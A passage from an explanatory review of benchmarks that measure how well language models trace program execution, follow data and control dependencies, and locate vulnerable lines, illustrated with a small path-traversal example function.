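| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
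| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models scored much higher with reasoning on. Across all four parts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8 per cent with high reasoning and 25.2 per cent with it off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 63.8 to 8.6 per cent, and Qwen3.8-27B from 39.4 to 6.3 per cent. The gaps aren't strictly comparable between models, because the settings mean slightly different things at each company and "off" for GPT-5.6 Sol was actually the lowest level available.

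The four models with high reasoning also score much closer together on short runs than on anything else. Qwen3.8-27B trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 points on the shorter-running input but by 49 on both state questions. Comparing the models on short outputs alone would make them seem nearly equal.

Part of the drop on state questions probably comes from exact-match grading. In the NAND example, the state after the loop includes the final answer plus two more variables, so a model can get the output right and still get the state wrong. Formatting is a less likely cause, because the graders gave credit for correct answers even when the model ignored the requested outer format.

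The questions about the NetworkX routine were too hard to be informative. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 correctly, and every other setting got none right.

### Is it the length that does the damage?

The researchers compared 2,397 pairs of answers. Each pair came from the same setting and the same Python program, with one input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. The model was right only on the shorter run in 528 pairs and only on the longer run in 147. Among the pairs with high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26.

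That leaves 189 and 121 for the settings without reasoning, a much more even split. These models got most questions wrong on either input, so many of their changes may be due to chance. The clear evidence that the longer input is harder comes from models that reason.

The checkpoint benchmark can't show whether models lose track as runs get longer, as its developers acknowledge. Changing the input also changes which branches the program takes, how large the numbers get and how long the answer is. In the NAND example, the longer input requires more passes, but the model also has to read and count a string of 1,002 characters and give an answer of six digits instead of one. However, the longer input is perfectly regular and so has a formula, which 00110 does not. The checkpoint questions change even more, since they add new code, a stopping point and several values to report. To isolate the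 effect of length, someone would have to repeat the same work more times while keeping the branches, the size of the numbers and the form of the answer fixed.

An exploratory analysis, which the researchers added after review, gives another reason for caution. They compared programs within each part of the benchmark and controlled for the model and the source of the program. Each doubling of the run's length multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.05, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.99 to 1.11. If errors occurred independently at each step, as the formula for long chains assumes, doubling the length would square the chance of success and so at least double the odds of an error. The observed effect was far smaller. The estimate rose to 1.21 when they added a measure of how much data the program held over the whole run, but this measure overlaps so heavily with run length that neither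 estimate is very reliable.

A long-running program can be simple, and a model that finds a formula doesn't need more steps for a longer run. Complicated branching didn't reliably predict errors either. Difficulty seems to depend on things that neither run length nor the number of branches measures well.

### Different programs that do the same thing

A model might predict an output correctly because it has seen the program before. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving models several programs that solve the same problem in different ways. They used seven models to write solutions to 1,044 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and kept only solutions that passed the tests, had enough branching and were not too similar in wording. Human experts then chose 255 programs for 60 problems, with an average of 7.8 test inputs each.

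The other half of CoRE (2026) is 243 questions about intermediate states, about four per problem. The researchers recorded the variables as the programs ran. They had language models pick out error-prone steps and write questions about them, with answers copied from the recording. A typical question is what value a line assigns on the second pass of a loop. Five experts checked the programs and questions, which took about 110 hours.

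The main score combines the two halves:

RCS = *I* × *W*ₛ

RCS stands for reasoning consistency score. *I* is 1 if the model correctly predicts the output of every program in the problem on every test input, and 0 otherwise. *W*ₛ is the share of the problem's state questions the model answers correctly. The benchmark score is the average RCS over all problems.

Suppose a problem has four programs with eight test inputs each, and four state questions. A model that gets all 32 outputs and three of the four states right has *I* = 1 and *W*ₛ = 0.75, so its score is 0.75. If it gets one of the 32 outputs wrong, its score is 0, even if it answers every state question correctly. This rule is severe, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time on each output, with independent errors, would get all 32 right only 72 per cent of the time.

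Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between strict and ordinary accuracy as a lack of robustness to different ways of writing the same program. For GPT-5 under direct prompting, the gap looks like what independent errors would produce. The model was right on 95.44 per cent of programs, so if its errors were independent, it would get all four programs for a problem right about 83 per cent of the time. Its actual strict score was 84.62 per cent. Models usually did best on programs written by models from their own family, which is better evidence that they are sensitive to style.

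The most striking result is about states. Under direct prompting, with no instruction to work step by step, GPT-5 had a strict output score of 84.62 per cent but answered only 18.96 per cent of the state questions correctly. Its combined score was 15.93. When the prompt told it to execute the program step by step, its score on states rose to 64.93 per cent. (The strict percentages are all fractions of 91 rather than of the 60 problems described, so it's unclear exactly what they count.)

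### Does a wrong state mean a shallow answer?

Gao and colleagues call this pattern superficial execution, in which, they argue, models reach correct outputs through shallow shortcuts and make up the intermediate states. GPT-5's scores partly fit that description. Step-by-step prompting more than tripled its score on states but raised its strict output score by only three points, so it evidently could get most outputs right without being able to report the states.

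But it is possible to work out a result soundly without knowing the program's intermediate states. The formula *m*(*m* + 1) gives the answer to the NAND problem without the value of `ones` after pass 317. Someone who recognises that a function sorts a list can write down the sorted list without knowing its order after the third swap. In `export`, an ordinary user who asks for anything other than a report gets `None`, and line 7 is enough to prove it. Ignoring `path` in that proof isn't superficial, because `path` doesn't affect the result.

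The other models' scores suggest a further possibility, which is that the state questions were partly measuring something other than tracing.

| Model | Outputs (strict), direct prompt | States, direct prompt | States, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62% | 18.96% | 64.93% |
| o3 | 83.52% | 9.73% | 67.60% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.93% | 62.40% | 64.23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04% | 67.95% | 64.76% |
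| Gemini 2.5 | 41.76% | 27.73% | 64.74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.97% | 62.93% | 63.26% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.09% | 61.90% | 63.00% |
| Qwen-3 | 5.49% | 9.38% | 18.90% |

A low score on states probably doesn't mean that a model traces code only superficially. o3 scored far lower on states than Claude 3.7, but o3 is trained to work through a problem before answering, and Claude 3.7 got every output right on only 12 per cent of problems. With step-by-step prompting, seven of the eight models scored between 63 and 68 per cent on states, although their strict output scores with the same prompt ranged from 34 to 88 per cent. Such different models are unlikely to be equally good at tracing. Perhaps every model gets about a third of the questions wrong for some shared reason, such as ambiguous wording or an answer in an unexpected format. Comparing the models' answers question by question would show whether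 that's right.

The inference also has a simpler problem. The models answered the output and state questions separately, so a wrong answer about a state doesn't show how the model predicted the output.

The evidence for superficial execution is weak, but the concern is reasonable. All 255 programs in CoRE (2026) are correct solutions to published problems, so a model that recognises the problem could compute the right output from what the program is supposed to do, without tracing the code. Programs that look like familiar solutions but contain mistakes would help distinguish recognition from tracing, because recognition alone could give the wrong output. CoRE has no such programs, although security reviewers spend much of their time on that kind of code.

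A sound shortcut doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In a small pilot for the checkpoint benchmark, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about how each of 12 difficult programs behaves, such as a recurrence, and asked about each program three times. When the model returned only the output, its score rose from 24 to 26 correct answers out of 36. When it also had to explain its reasoning, the score stayed at 24. In some explanations, the model stated the rule perfectly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic, in reading the input or in copying out the result.

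### What goes wrong along the way

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, examined mistakes like these on a larger scale. They took 427 Python programs from HumanEval+ (HumanEval with better tests) and LiveCodeBench, and gave each one five ordinary inputs, five extreme ones (at the limits of what the program allows) and two invalid ones. Four reasoning models from 2025 got 85 to 98 per cent right, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the kind of input. The researchers sorted the failures into nine types after reading the reasoning behind them. Their counts for ordinary and extreme inputs add up to about 1,400 failures.

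| Type of error | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Gemini works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 9% | Claude runs a loop that counts down from −11 to 0, which should not run at all |
| Misreported output | 8% | Gemini reaches "aaayyyaba" and reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 8% | Gemini leaves out updates inside a loop |
| Missing checks or faulty logic | 7% | Claude treats 2,639 as prime |
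| Misread input | 7% | a model gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 6% | Gemini judges two different characters to be equal |
| Built-in functions | 4% | Claude cannot work out an MD5 hash, a scrambled fingerprint of a text |
| Invented results | 2% | Gemini reports a time-out that does not happen |

Many of these are slips rather than misunderstandings. For a sample of 439 computation errors, the researchers wrote a line of Python that did the calculation correctly and gave the model the result, along with the correct part of its reasoning. That fixed 58 per cent of the errors. The test is generous, because someone had already found the mistake and chosen the right calculation. The other failures had further causes, such as a wrong branch later on or a model that didn't properly use the corrected value.

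Abdollahi and colleagues also found that the programs models failed on had fewer branches on average than the programs they succeeded on. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that every model failed more often on LiveCodeBench, where the programs are more complex.

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set a different task, in which arithmetic slips were far less prominent. Models received the complete path of a run, with the outcome of every condition, and had to find an input that would make the program follow it. The 509 paths averaged 233 statements and 103 branches. The best model, o4-mini, found a correct input for 65.6 per cent of them. Reasoning models still did well on paths with 10 to 50 branches, where other models' scores dropped, but beyond 50 branches both kinds were erratic and mostly scored below 40 per cent.

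The researchers looked for the first mistake in 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failures. Only one was a miscalculation. Twenty-seven were misunderstandings of the code, including 13 about library functions, 7 about loops and 6 about conditions or loops written on a single line. Another 13 were errors of reasoning, for example about functions that call themselves, and 5 were errors in recalling which way a branch had gone. The difference from the other study probably comes more from the tasks than the models. Abdollahi and colleagues' extreme inputs include very large numbers, while the programs here make heavy use of specialised data structures. A breakdown of errors in one kind of code therefore can't predict what will go wrong in another, and web applications like the one around `export` rely heavily on library functions.

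Wang, Liu and colleagues also asked models to recognise infeasible paths, which no input can follow because their conditions contradict each other. In `export`, for example, an ordinary user can't reach line 8 with an uncleaned name, because `kind` can't meet both the condition for skipping line 5 and the condition for passing line 7. A reviewer who misses this contradiction raises a false alarm about ordinary users, and one who wrongly sees a contradiction in the administrator's route may dismiss a path that is feasible.

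Models missed infeasible paths and also labelled feasible paths as infeasible. They had to label 2,010 paths through programs that can crash by dividing by zero, marking each path as valid, infeasible or leading to the crash. Qwen3-235B got 82.9 per cent right, but always answering that the path led to the crash would have scored 71.9 per cent. It recognised only 6.6 per cent of the infeasible paths. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 96.5 per cent of them, but only because it called so many paths infeasible, and it was right just 18.4 per cent of the time when it did so.

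In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the division by zero but, after further reasoning, wrongly concluded that the path was infeasible because of a later condition that the program would never reach. Its accuracy was 46.8 per cent when its reasoning was shorter than 3,000 tokens and 26.5 per cent when it was longer. The pattern persisted among paths of similar length and among those that a similar number of other models had solved, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to harder paths prompting longer reasoning. The large benefit of reasoning for predicting outputs evidently doesn't extend to every question about a program's behaviour.

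### Why the values in between matter for security

Asking a model to predict the output of `export` is often a poor test. When an administrator asks for "../keys.txt" as a "summary", the function returns the file's contents, which nobody can predict from the code. *CRUXEval* reasonably excludes functions with outside effects, because its answers must follow from the code and input alone. But sinks have such effects, so this rule also excludes much of the code that interests a security reviewer.

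A checkpoint just before line 8 solves the problem. The value of `path` there is "/srv/exports/../keys.txt", which follows from the code and can be graded by exact match. If the administrator had asked for "q3.txt" instead, `path` would be "/srv/exports/q3.txt". Both requests run the same lines and return a file's contents, but the harmless one and the dangerous one pass different values to the sink.

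Sometimes a program's output is predictable but doesn't reveal the danger. A programmer might add a line after line 6 that opens the file at `path` to check its size. An ordinary user who asks for "../keys.txt" as a "summary" would still get `None`, and a model could still prove it from line 7 alone. But by the time line 7 runs, the program has already opened a file outside the permitted folder.

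## Can models trace which parts of a program affect which?

By mid-2025, the best models could usually tell whether one variable in a short function affects another. They were much less reliable at giving the steps that connect the two, and they rarely listed everything that affects a given variable. Security reviewers often need the full list, because an attacker may control an influence that the model missed.

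### Why one run isn't enough

A reviewer who perfectly traces a request for a "report" will find nothing wrong with `export`, but still needs to know whether any request could bring an uncleaned name to line 8. There are too many possible requests to trace one at a time, so the reviewer has to work out which parts of the code can affect which others on any run.

A single trace can also miss an influence, because it shows only the lines that ran. When `kind` is "summary", line 5 doesn't run and `path` contains the raw file name, but the trace doesn't show that `kind` affected `path`.

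### Three kinds of dependency

*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a Purdue University benchmark unrelated to CoRE (2026), tests models on three standard relations between parts of a program. It labels each variable with the line where it gets its value, so `export` has both a name₂, the raw file name, and a name₅, the cleaned one.

A variable has a direct data dependency on another if the line that assigns it uses the other's value. In `export`, path₆ depends directly on name₅, and also on name₂ because line 5 doesn't always run. A transitive data dependency is a chain of direct ones, such as name₂ → name₅ → path₆.

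Line B has a direct control dependency on line A if one outcome of A's condition guarantees that B runs and another outcome may prevent it from running. In `export`, line 5 depends on line 4, and line 8 depends on line 7. Line 9 also depends on line 7, even though it isn't indented under line 7, because the function ends at line 8 whenever line 7's condition is true. Control dependencies form chains when one condition is nested inside another, which doesn't happen in `export`.

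Information flow includes both kinds of influence. An explicit flow is a data dependency. An implicit flow occurs when a condition reads one variable and controls whether a line assigns another. Line 4 reads kind₃ and controls whether line 5 assigns name₅, so there is an implicit flow from kind₃ to name₅. A transitive flow can combine the two, as in kind₃ → name₅ → path₆. Through this flow, the visitor's choice of `kind` affects which file the server opens, even though path₆ has no data dependency on kind₃.

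Knowing all these dependencies isn't enough to find the flaw. Deleting `user.is_admin or` from line 7 fixes the function but changes none of them. The raw name still reaches path₆ on some runs, and line 8 still depends on line 7, but line 8 no longer executes on the runs where the raw name reaches path₆. A model could therefore answer every dependency question about `path` correctly and still be unable to tell the flawed version from the fixed one.

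### The questions and their answers

CoRe (2025) has 12,553 questions about 180 functions, each taken from a different program. Of the questions, 4,614 are on data dependency, 3,652 on control dependency and 4,287 on information flow. The functions are 21 to 100 lines long, and 60 are in C or C++, 60 in Java and 60 in Python. Half of the functions come from CodeNet, IBM's collection of solutions to programming problems, and half from the Google Code Jam contests.

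Running the code can't supply the answers, for the reasons above, and it is mathematically impossible for a program to answer all such questions correctly for all code. Existing analysis tools mostly work on a translated form of a program instead of its source text, and Xie and colleagues knew of no practical tool that could answer these questions for Python. They wrote their own tool to produce draft labels. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years' experience in program analysis, then checked every function, and a third settled disagreements. The agreement rate was 87.5 per cent. Each function took about 37 minutes per person, or about 220 hours in total for two people. The researchers labelled only direct data and control dependencies, and derived the chains and information flows from those.

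In one type of question, the model gets two variables or lines and must decide whether the first affects the second. A "yes" answer must include a chain of direct steps, and any valid chain is accepted. In the other type, the model gets only a target and must list everything that affects it. For information flow into path₆, the answer would be name₂, name₅ and kind₃, not counting the function's parameters and the constant `BASE`.

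The researchers designed the questions to be tricky. When the right answer is "no", the two variables usually look related, because one comes shortly before the other or they share a loop. On 400 randomly drawn information-flow questions, Claude 3.5 gave correct chains 2 to 6 percentage points more often than on the tricky ones, depending on the programming language.

### Existence, chains and complete lists

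The main results come from CoRe Lite, a sample of 1,584 questions. Xie and colleagues use F1 to score whether a model recognises that a dependency exists. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true dependencies for which the model answers "yes".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with no skill can get an F1 score that looks high. The correct answer to 58 per cent of the information-flow questions in CoRe Lite is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 58 per cent and an F1 of 73 per cent.

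The correct trace rate treats a chain as correct only if every step in it is a direct dependency, so one skipped step makes it wrong. The paper defines the rate as a share of the chains a model offers, but the published figures fit a share of all true dependencies. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.48 per cent for information flow in C and C++ matches 63 out of 92. If so, a model is also penalised for dependencies it misses. The paper scores lists by exact match, ignoring order.

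These are the results for information flow, with precision and recall for the lists added to show how close the wrong ones came.

| Model | Existence (F1) | Correct trace rate | Complete list (exact match) | List precision | List recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.79% | 68.66% | 26.73% | 93.48% | 89.71% |
| o3 | 92.13% | 52.37% | 15.61% | 94.43% | 78.53% |
| o4-mini | 84.08% | 42.32% | 8.90% | 95.12% | 51.96% |
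| Claude 3.7 | 81.57% | 39.90% | 6.92% | 90.44% | 58.70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.49% | 15.98% | 1.59% | 64.61% | 25.74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.51% | 29.85% | 4.74% | 97.07% | 20.05% |

Llama 3.1 scored barely higher at detecting whether a flow exists than it would have by always answering yes, and Qwen3 scored lower. Qwen3's yes answers were almost always correct, but it missed nearly half of the true flows, which sharply lowered its F1 score.

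Gemini recognised 96 per cent of the true information flows and gave a correct chain for about 72 per cent of those it recognised. For data and control dependencies, it gave a correct chain for about 96 per cent of those it recognised. It could evidently follow either relation alone but had trouble when a chain mixed assignments with conditions. Most of its mistakes were skipped steps, and fewer than 1 per cent of the steps it gave in information-flow chains were false. A skipped step can be the important one for a security reviewer. For example, a chain that goes straight from kind₃ to path₆ is right about the influence but leaves out line 5, where the cleaning happens.

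The fall from 94.79 to 26.73 per cent exaggerates how much worse Gemini was at listing influences, because exact match is much stricter than F1. The average target in the information-flow questions has 17.0 influences, compared with 7.7 for data dependency and 4.0 for control dependency. A model that had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each influence, and never added a false one, would get 81 per cent of four-item lists exactly right but only 42 per cent of 17-item lists. Gemini's exact match scores also fell as the lists got longer, from 75.66 per cent for control dependency to 49.43 for data dependency and 26.73 for information flow.

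On average, its information-flow lists contained about nine-tenths of the correct entries. That is good enough for a list that a person will check, but not for one used to rule out danger. o3 missed about a fifth of the influences, and Claude 3.7 missed about two-fifths.

Labelling errors would also affect long lists more. If the researchers had mislabelled 1 per cent of influences, with the errors spread evenly, about 16 per cent of lists of 17 would contain a mistake, and a perfect answer to those would score zero. The real error rate is unknown.

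The limit on answer length may also have lowered some scores. Xie and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model's hidden working can count towards such a cap. For *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild part of the benchmark and run its 489 paired control-dependency questions on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the cap, 15 answers were unusable and F1 was 80.20 per cent; without it, every answer was usable and F1 was 94.58 per cent. *Croissant Tasks* attributes most of the gap to the 15 unusable answers, but those could lower F1 by only three or four points, so something else must have contributed. The original test gave 92.49 per cent with the cap, so the cap probably had little effect on these questions. It could have had more effect on the long lists, which take more working.

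### What makes a function hard

The correct trace rate was 24 to 45 points lower, depending on the model, for functions with many conditions than for those with few. It was only 9 to 16 points lower for the longest functions (81 to 100 lines) than for the shortest (21 to 40). The number of conditions therefore seems to matter more than length, but longer functions tend to contain more conditions, and Xie and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

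This differs from the results on predicting outputs, where models didn't reliably make more errors on code with complicated branching. The difference makes sense, because a run takes only one branch at each condition, while a dependency can come through any branch. In a function with ten independent two-way conditions in a row, a dependency could come through any of 1,024 routes.

Early exits, such as a `return` partway through a function, lowered exact match on lists by up to 21.7 points. They create dependencies that the layout of the code doesn't show, such as line 9's dependence on line 7. If `export` had another 20 lines after line 8, they would all depend on line 7 too. Early exits therefore make the lists longer, which probably explains part of the drop.

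The largest effect came from reversed order, where the variable that might have the influence appears later in the code than the one it might affect. This happens in loops, as in the NAND-counting program, where the last branch of the loop sets `zeros` and `ones` and an earlier line reads them on the next pass. Reversed order lowered F1 for existence by up to 49.5 points, with Claude 3.7 affected most. F1 also falls when true dependencies are rarer, even if a model recognises them equally well, so the drop may overstate the difficulty. Adding an example of a reversed dependency to the prompt made almost no difference to Claude 3.5, which suggests that it hadn't simply misunderstood the question.

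When the researchers asked only whether a dependency existed, without asking for a chain, the models' "yes" answers were more often right, but the models missed more true dependencies. Asking for a chain apparently made them more likely to say yes. Someone who asks a model to "show the path from this input to that file operation" may therefore get more false alarms than someone who asks whether such a path exists.

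### Beyond a single function

`export` couldn't be in CoRe (2025) because it is too short and calls `clean` and `read_file`. Xie and colleagues chose only functions that call no others in their own program, because dependencies across functions are hard to label and the relevant code may not all fit in a prompt. But whether `export` is safe depends on what `clean` does, and most real reviews involve questions like that. The ten models Xie and colleagues tested are also from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

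*ICALL-BENCH* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole programs. The questions are about indirect calls, in which a program calls whichever function a variable currently points to. If `export` took its cleaning function from such a variable, a reviewer would need to know every function the variable could point to. Finding them all means following data dependencies through the rest of the program. Two earlier benchmarks, TraceEval and CG-Bench, test models on calls between functions in source code, but use smaller, preselected pieces of code.

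The researchers took 50 open-source C and C++ programs, averaging 74,746 lines and 941 functions, and compiled each in two ways. They removed the names of functions and variables, so the test also measures how well a model reads machine code. To find which functions the calls reach, they ran each program for 24 hours on automatically generated inputs and recorded 40,564 pairs of a call and its target. Because these recordings can miss possible targets, they also planted 802 calls whose complete sets of targets they knew, along with decoy functions that nothing calls.

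A model succeeds on a program only if it finds every recorded target, adds no false targets to the planted calls and names no decoys. This test is very strict because a program can have thousands of indirect calls. It is also slightly generous, because a model can still succeed if it misses a target that isn't in the recording.

When the models worked as agents with tools for inspecting the compiled code, but were not allowed to run it, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81 per cent of the programs and GPT-5.6 Sol on 72 per cent. Three smaller models scored between 23 and 46 per cent. A specialised analysis tool, BinDSA, succeeded on none. When the models had no tools and received the whole program as text, Opus 5 succeeded on 24 of the 50 compiled programs that were small enough to try, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 16. Only nine of Opus 5's 26 failures were wrong answers. In the other 17, the program exceeded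 the model's context limit or the model didn't finish the list. Much of the benefit of tools for Opus 5 may therefore have come from letting it read a large program in pieces.

The remaining mistakes seem similar to those made in single functions. In one program, a variable initially points to a standard memory function, and a later line replaces it with one of the program's own. Some agents stopped at the initial value. In another program, the stronger agents mostly found three of a call's four targets. They usually missed a default value, which a comparison just before the call seems to rule out by sending the program to another branch. That branch can lead back to the call, so the default is still a possible target.

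The results can't be compared directly with those from CoRe (2025) because the tasks are too different. But they show that by late 2026 the best agents could often list every dependency of one kind across hundreds of functions, which would have been surprising given the 2025 results on functions of under 100 lines.

### Proving an answer instead of looking it up

Both benchmarks need a stored answer, which gets harder to produce as programs grow. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) avoid this by having software try to prove that a model's answer is complete. Their agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarizes which of a function's inputs can pass data to which of its outputs. A summary is sound if it includes every flow that can occur. It may also include flows that can't occur, but those can cause false alarms later.

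The checker starts with all conceivable flows and removes the ones in the summary. If the summary is sound, none of the remaining flows can occur, so the checker tries to prove that each is impossible. It uses quick tests first. For example, no data can flow out of an input that the function never reads, or into an object that it never modifies. If those tests aren't enough, the checker traces data through the function's own lines but not through the functions it calls. It then works out the loosest summaries of the called functions that would still rule out the remaining flows, and checks those summaries the same way.

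Their worked example is a function in the language Go that reads a web request, writes it to a log, and returns either an error message or nothing. The agent's summary has one flow, from the request to the log. Three flows must then be impossible:

- from the request to the returned value
- from the log to the returned value
- from the log back into the request

The returned value is always a fixed message or nothing, which rules out the first two forbidden flows. To rule out the last, the checker looks at the two functions that handle the request. One is a complicated parser, but the checker can assume that everything in the request flows into the parser's result, because this doesn't create a forbidden flow. The other writes to the log and never modifies the request, so nothing can flow back into the request. The checker can therefore establish that the summary is sound without tracing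 data through the parser.

Kishor and colleagues tested 97 summaries from six Go projects. Some summaries stand for many interchangeable versions of a function, so together they cover 2,535 functions. The checker proved the summaries sound for 93 per cent of these functions. For another 2 per cent, it also found a proof, but the code used features that the analysis can't fully handle. It found no proof for the remaining 118 functions, or 5 per cent, though their summaries may still be correct.

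The 93 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because, for more than 2,000 of the functions, the agent's summary allowed every possible flow. Such a summary is sound by definition and needs no proof. The 118 failures are more than a fifth of the cases that needed proof. However, they aren't 118 separate mistakes, because they all come from one project, where a summary had to hold for many versions.

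The loose summaries caused no additional false alarms when the researchers used them to look for forbidden data flows in the six projects. Without summaries, the analysis of three projects hadn't finished after 30 minutes. With them, the check and the analysis together took less than four minutes for each of the three, not counting the time the agent took to write the summaries.

The proofs assume, among other things, that parts of a program running at the same time don't interfere with each other's data. They also cover only explicit flows, not the effects of conditions, which gave models so much trouble in CoRe (2025). A summary of `export` could count as sound even if it left out `user`, which affects the result only through the condition on line 7. But the flaw in `export` exists only because line 7 treats administrators differently.

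## Can models find where untrusted data enters and where it can do harm?

The best models can find nearly all the flows from source to sink in small test apps when they have tools for browsing code. They are much worse at finding a flaw in a large, unfamiliar project, and they often report a flaw even after someone has fixed it.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers who say that a model "finds" sources, sinks or vulnerabilities may mean any of four tasks.

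| Task | Question about `export` | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a function | What role does `read_file` play? | It is a sink |
| Point to a line | Where does the program do the dangerous thing? | Line 8 |
| Join a source to a sink | Can the file name from line 2 affect what line 8 opens? | Yes, through line 6 |
| Notice a missing or misplaced check | Can the name arrive uncleaned? | Yes, if an administrator asks for anything but a report |

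Fixing line 7 changes only the answer to the last of the four tasks. The other three matter mainly because a reviewer can use them to decide where to look, which can be most of the work in a project with thousands of files.

### Why names can mislead

Function names can help identify sources and sinks. Lin's labelling system starts with functions whose names suggest a role, such as `getInput` or `sendRequest`, and also uses documentation and the project's history. But a name only shows what a programmer meant the function to do, perhaps years ago.

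*Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, a talk by Konstantinov and Iarlykanova at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, shows a restaurant application with a function called `get_trusted_restaurant_id`. Unless an earlier step has stored a restaurant's number, the function reads one from the visitor's request, which can't be trusted, and deletes it from the request. The program calls the function once to check permission and again to choose which restaurant's menu to change. If the request contains a list of two numbers, the two calls return different ones, so the program can check permission for one restaurant and change the menu of another.

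Understanding what a function does isn't enough to determine its role. `read_file` is harmless in a program that only opens its own settings file. A function that replaces angle brackets so that text is safe to display on a web page is a sanitizer for that purpose, but it leaves `../` unchanged and so wouldn't protect `export`. A fair classification question has to specify the weakness and show how the program uses the function.

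Models sometimes flag a suspicious-looking operation without accounting for the code around it. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often warned that a pointer might be null when the program had already checked it. GPT-4.1 also flagged a line that freed memory because any later use of that memory would be dangerous, but the function returned immediately afterwards without using it.

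### How to score a location

Suppose a model is asked which lines of `export` are sources or sinks. The correct answer is lines 2, 3 and 8, and the model answers 2, 6 and 8. Two of its three lines are correct, so its precision is 2/3. It found two of the three correct lines, so its recall is also 2/3, and so is its F1. It scores zero on exact match. Its overlap score is the number of lines in both answers divided by the number in either, which is 2/4. *VulDetectBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) included this score to stop models from gaining credit by listing a lot of code.

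| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 8 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All nine lines | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

None of these scores reflects how much each mistake matters. An added line 6 takes a reviewer a few seconds to check, and it is relevant anyway because it builds the path. Leaving out line 3 is worse, because the visitor's choice of `kind` determines whether the cleaning happens.

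It is better to decide in advance which inexact answers to accept than to give credit for any line close to the right one, since line 9 is next to the sink and harmless. Ahmed and colleagues did this for answers that also gave a correct explanation. They accepted an answer that named the sink instead of the place where the flaw began, one that named a single location when the fix changed several, and one that included up to two unrelated statements. These rules suit a person who will read the whole function, but they would be too generous for a program that edits whatever lines the model names.

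A bigger problem is that benchmarks define the correct location differently. Some use the trigger site, where the unsafe operation happens. Others use the patch site, the code that the fix changed, which is easy to extract from a project's history. If someone fixed `export` by editing only line 7, the patch site would be line 7, and the answer "2, 3 and 8" would score zero.

Some systems write out the vulnerable line instead of giving its number, and may produce a line that isn't in the program. A grader can match that output to the most similar real line, but *X-LocVul* (2026) treats it as a separate question whether matching makes the location more accurate. The line with the most similar wording could easily be the wrong one.

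### From a yes or no to the exact line

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, now mainly of historical interest, has five tasks of increasing depth, all on C and C++ programs. The model must decide whether a program is vulnerable, pick the type of weakness from five options, list the variables and function calls involved, locate the root cause, and locate the line that triggers the harm. The best of 17 models scored over 80 per cent on the first two tasks, but none reached 30 per cent on either of the last two.

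Part of that drop comes from the format, since a yes-or-no answer is much easier to guess than a line. The first two tasks also include artificial programs, while the last three use 100 programs from real projects. But the models still did much worse on location when Liu and colleagues compared all five tasks on those same 100 programs. The strict score for the type of weakness gives half credit for a correct but broader category, so a model that answered CWE-22 for a CWE-23 flaw would get half a point.

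*SecVulEval* tests whether models can identify the vulnerable statements in a function. It contains 25,440 C and C++ functions, but the researchers used a sample of 300 because they graded the answers by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 53.89 per cent for recognising vulnerable functions and 23.83 per cent for naming the vulnerable statements with a correct explanation.

Both figures overstate the model's performance. About 120 of the 300 functions were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every function would have scored 57 per cent on the first measure. The published percentages are consistent with the model flagging 215 functions, of which 90 were vulnerable, and correctly identifying the flaw in 33. By the paper's definition, the other 57 vulnerable functions it flagged count as missed flaws, but the published recall seems to leave them out. Including them would lower the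 F1 for statements to about 20 per cent.

Newer models still have this gap. *RustMizan* (2026) tested four models, including Claude 4.6, on 173 samples of Rust code. The models correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 56 to 65 per cent of cases, but always answering "vulnerable" would have been right in 54.9 per cent. Their F1 scores for identifying the vulnerable lines were between 17 and 23 per cent. These scores were higher when the models saw only the relevant function instead of the whole file or package, so some of the difficulty is in searching the code.

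### Finding the flaw in a whole project

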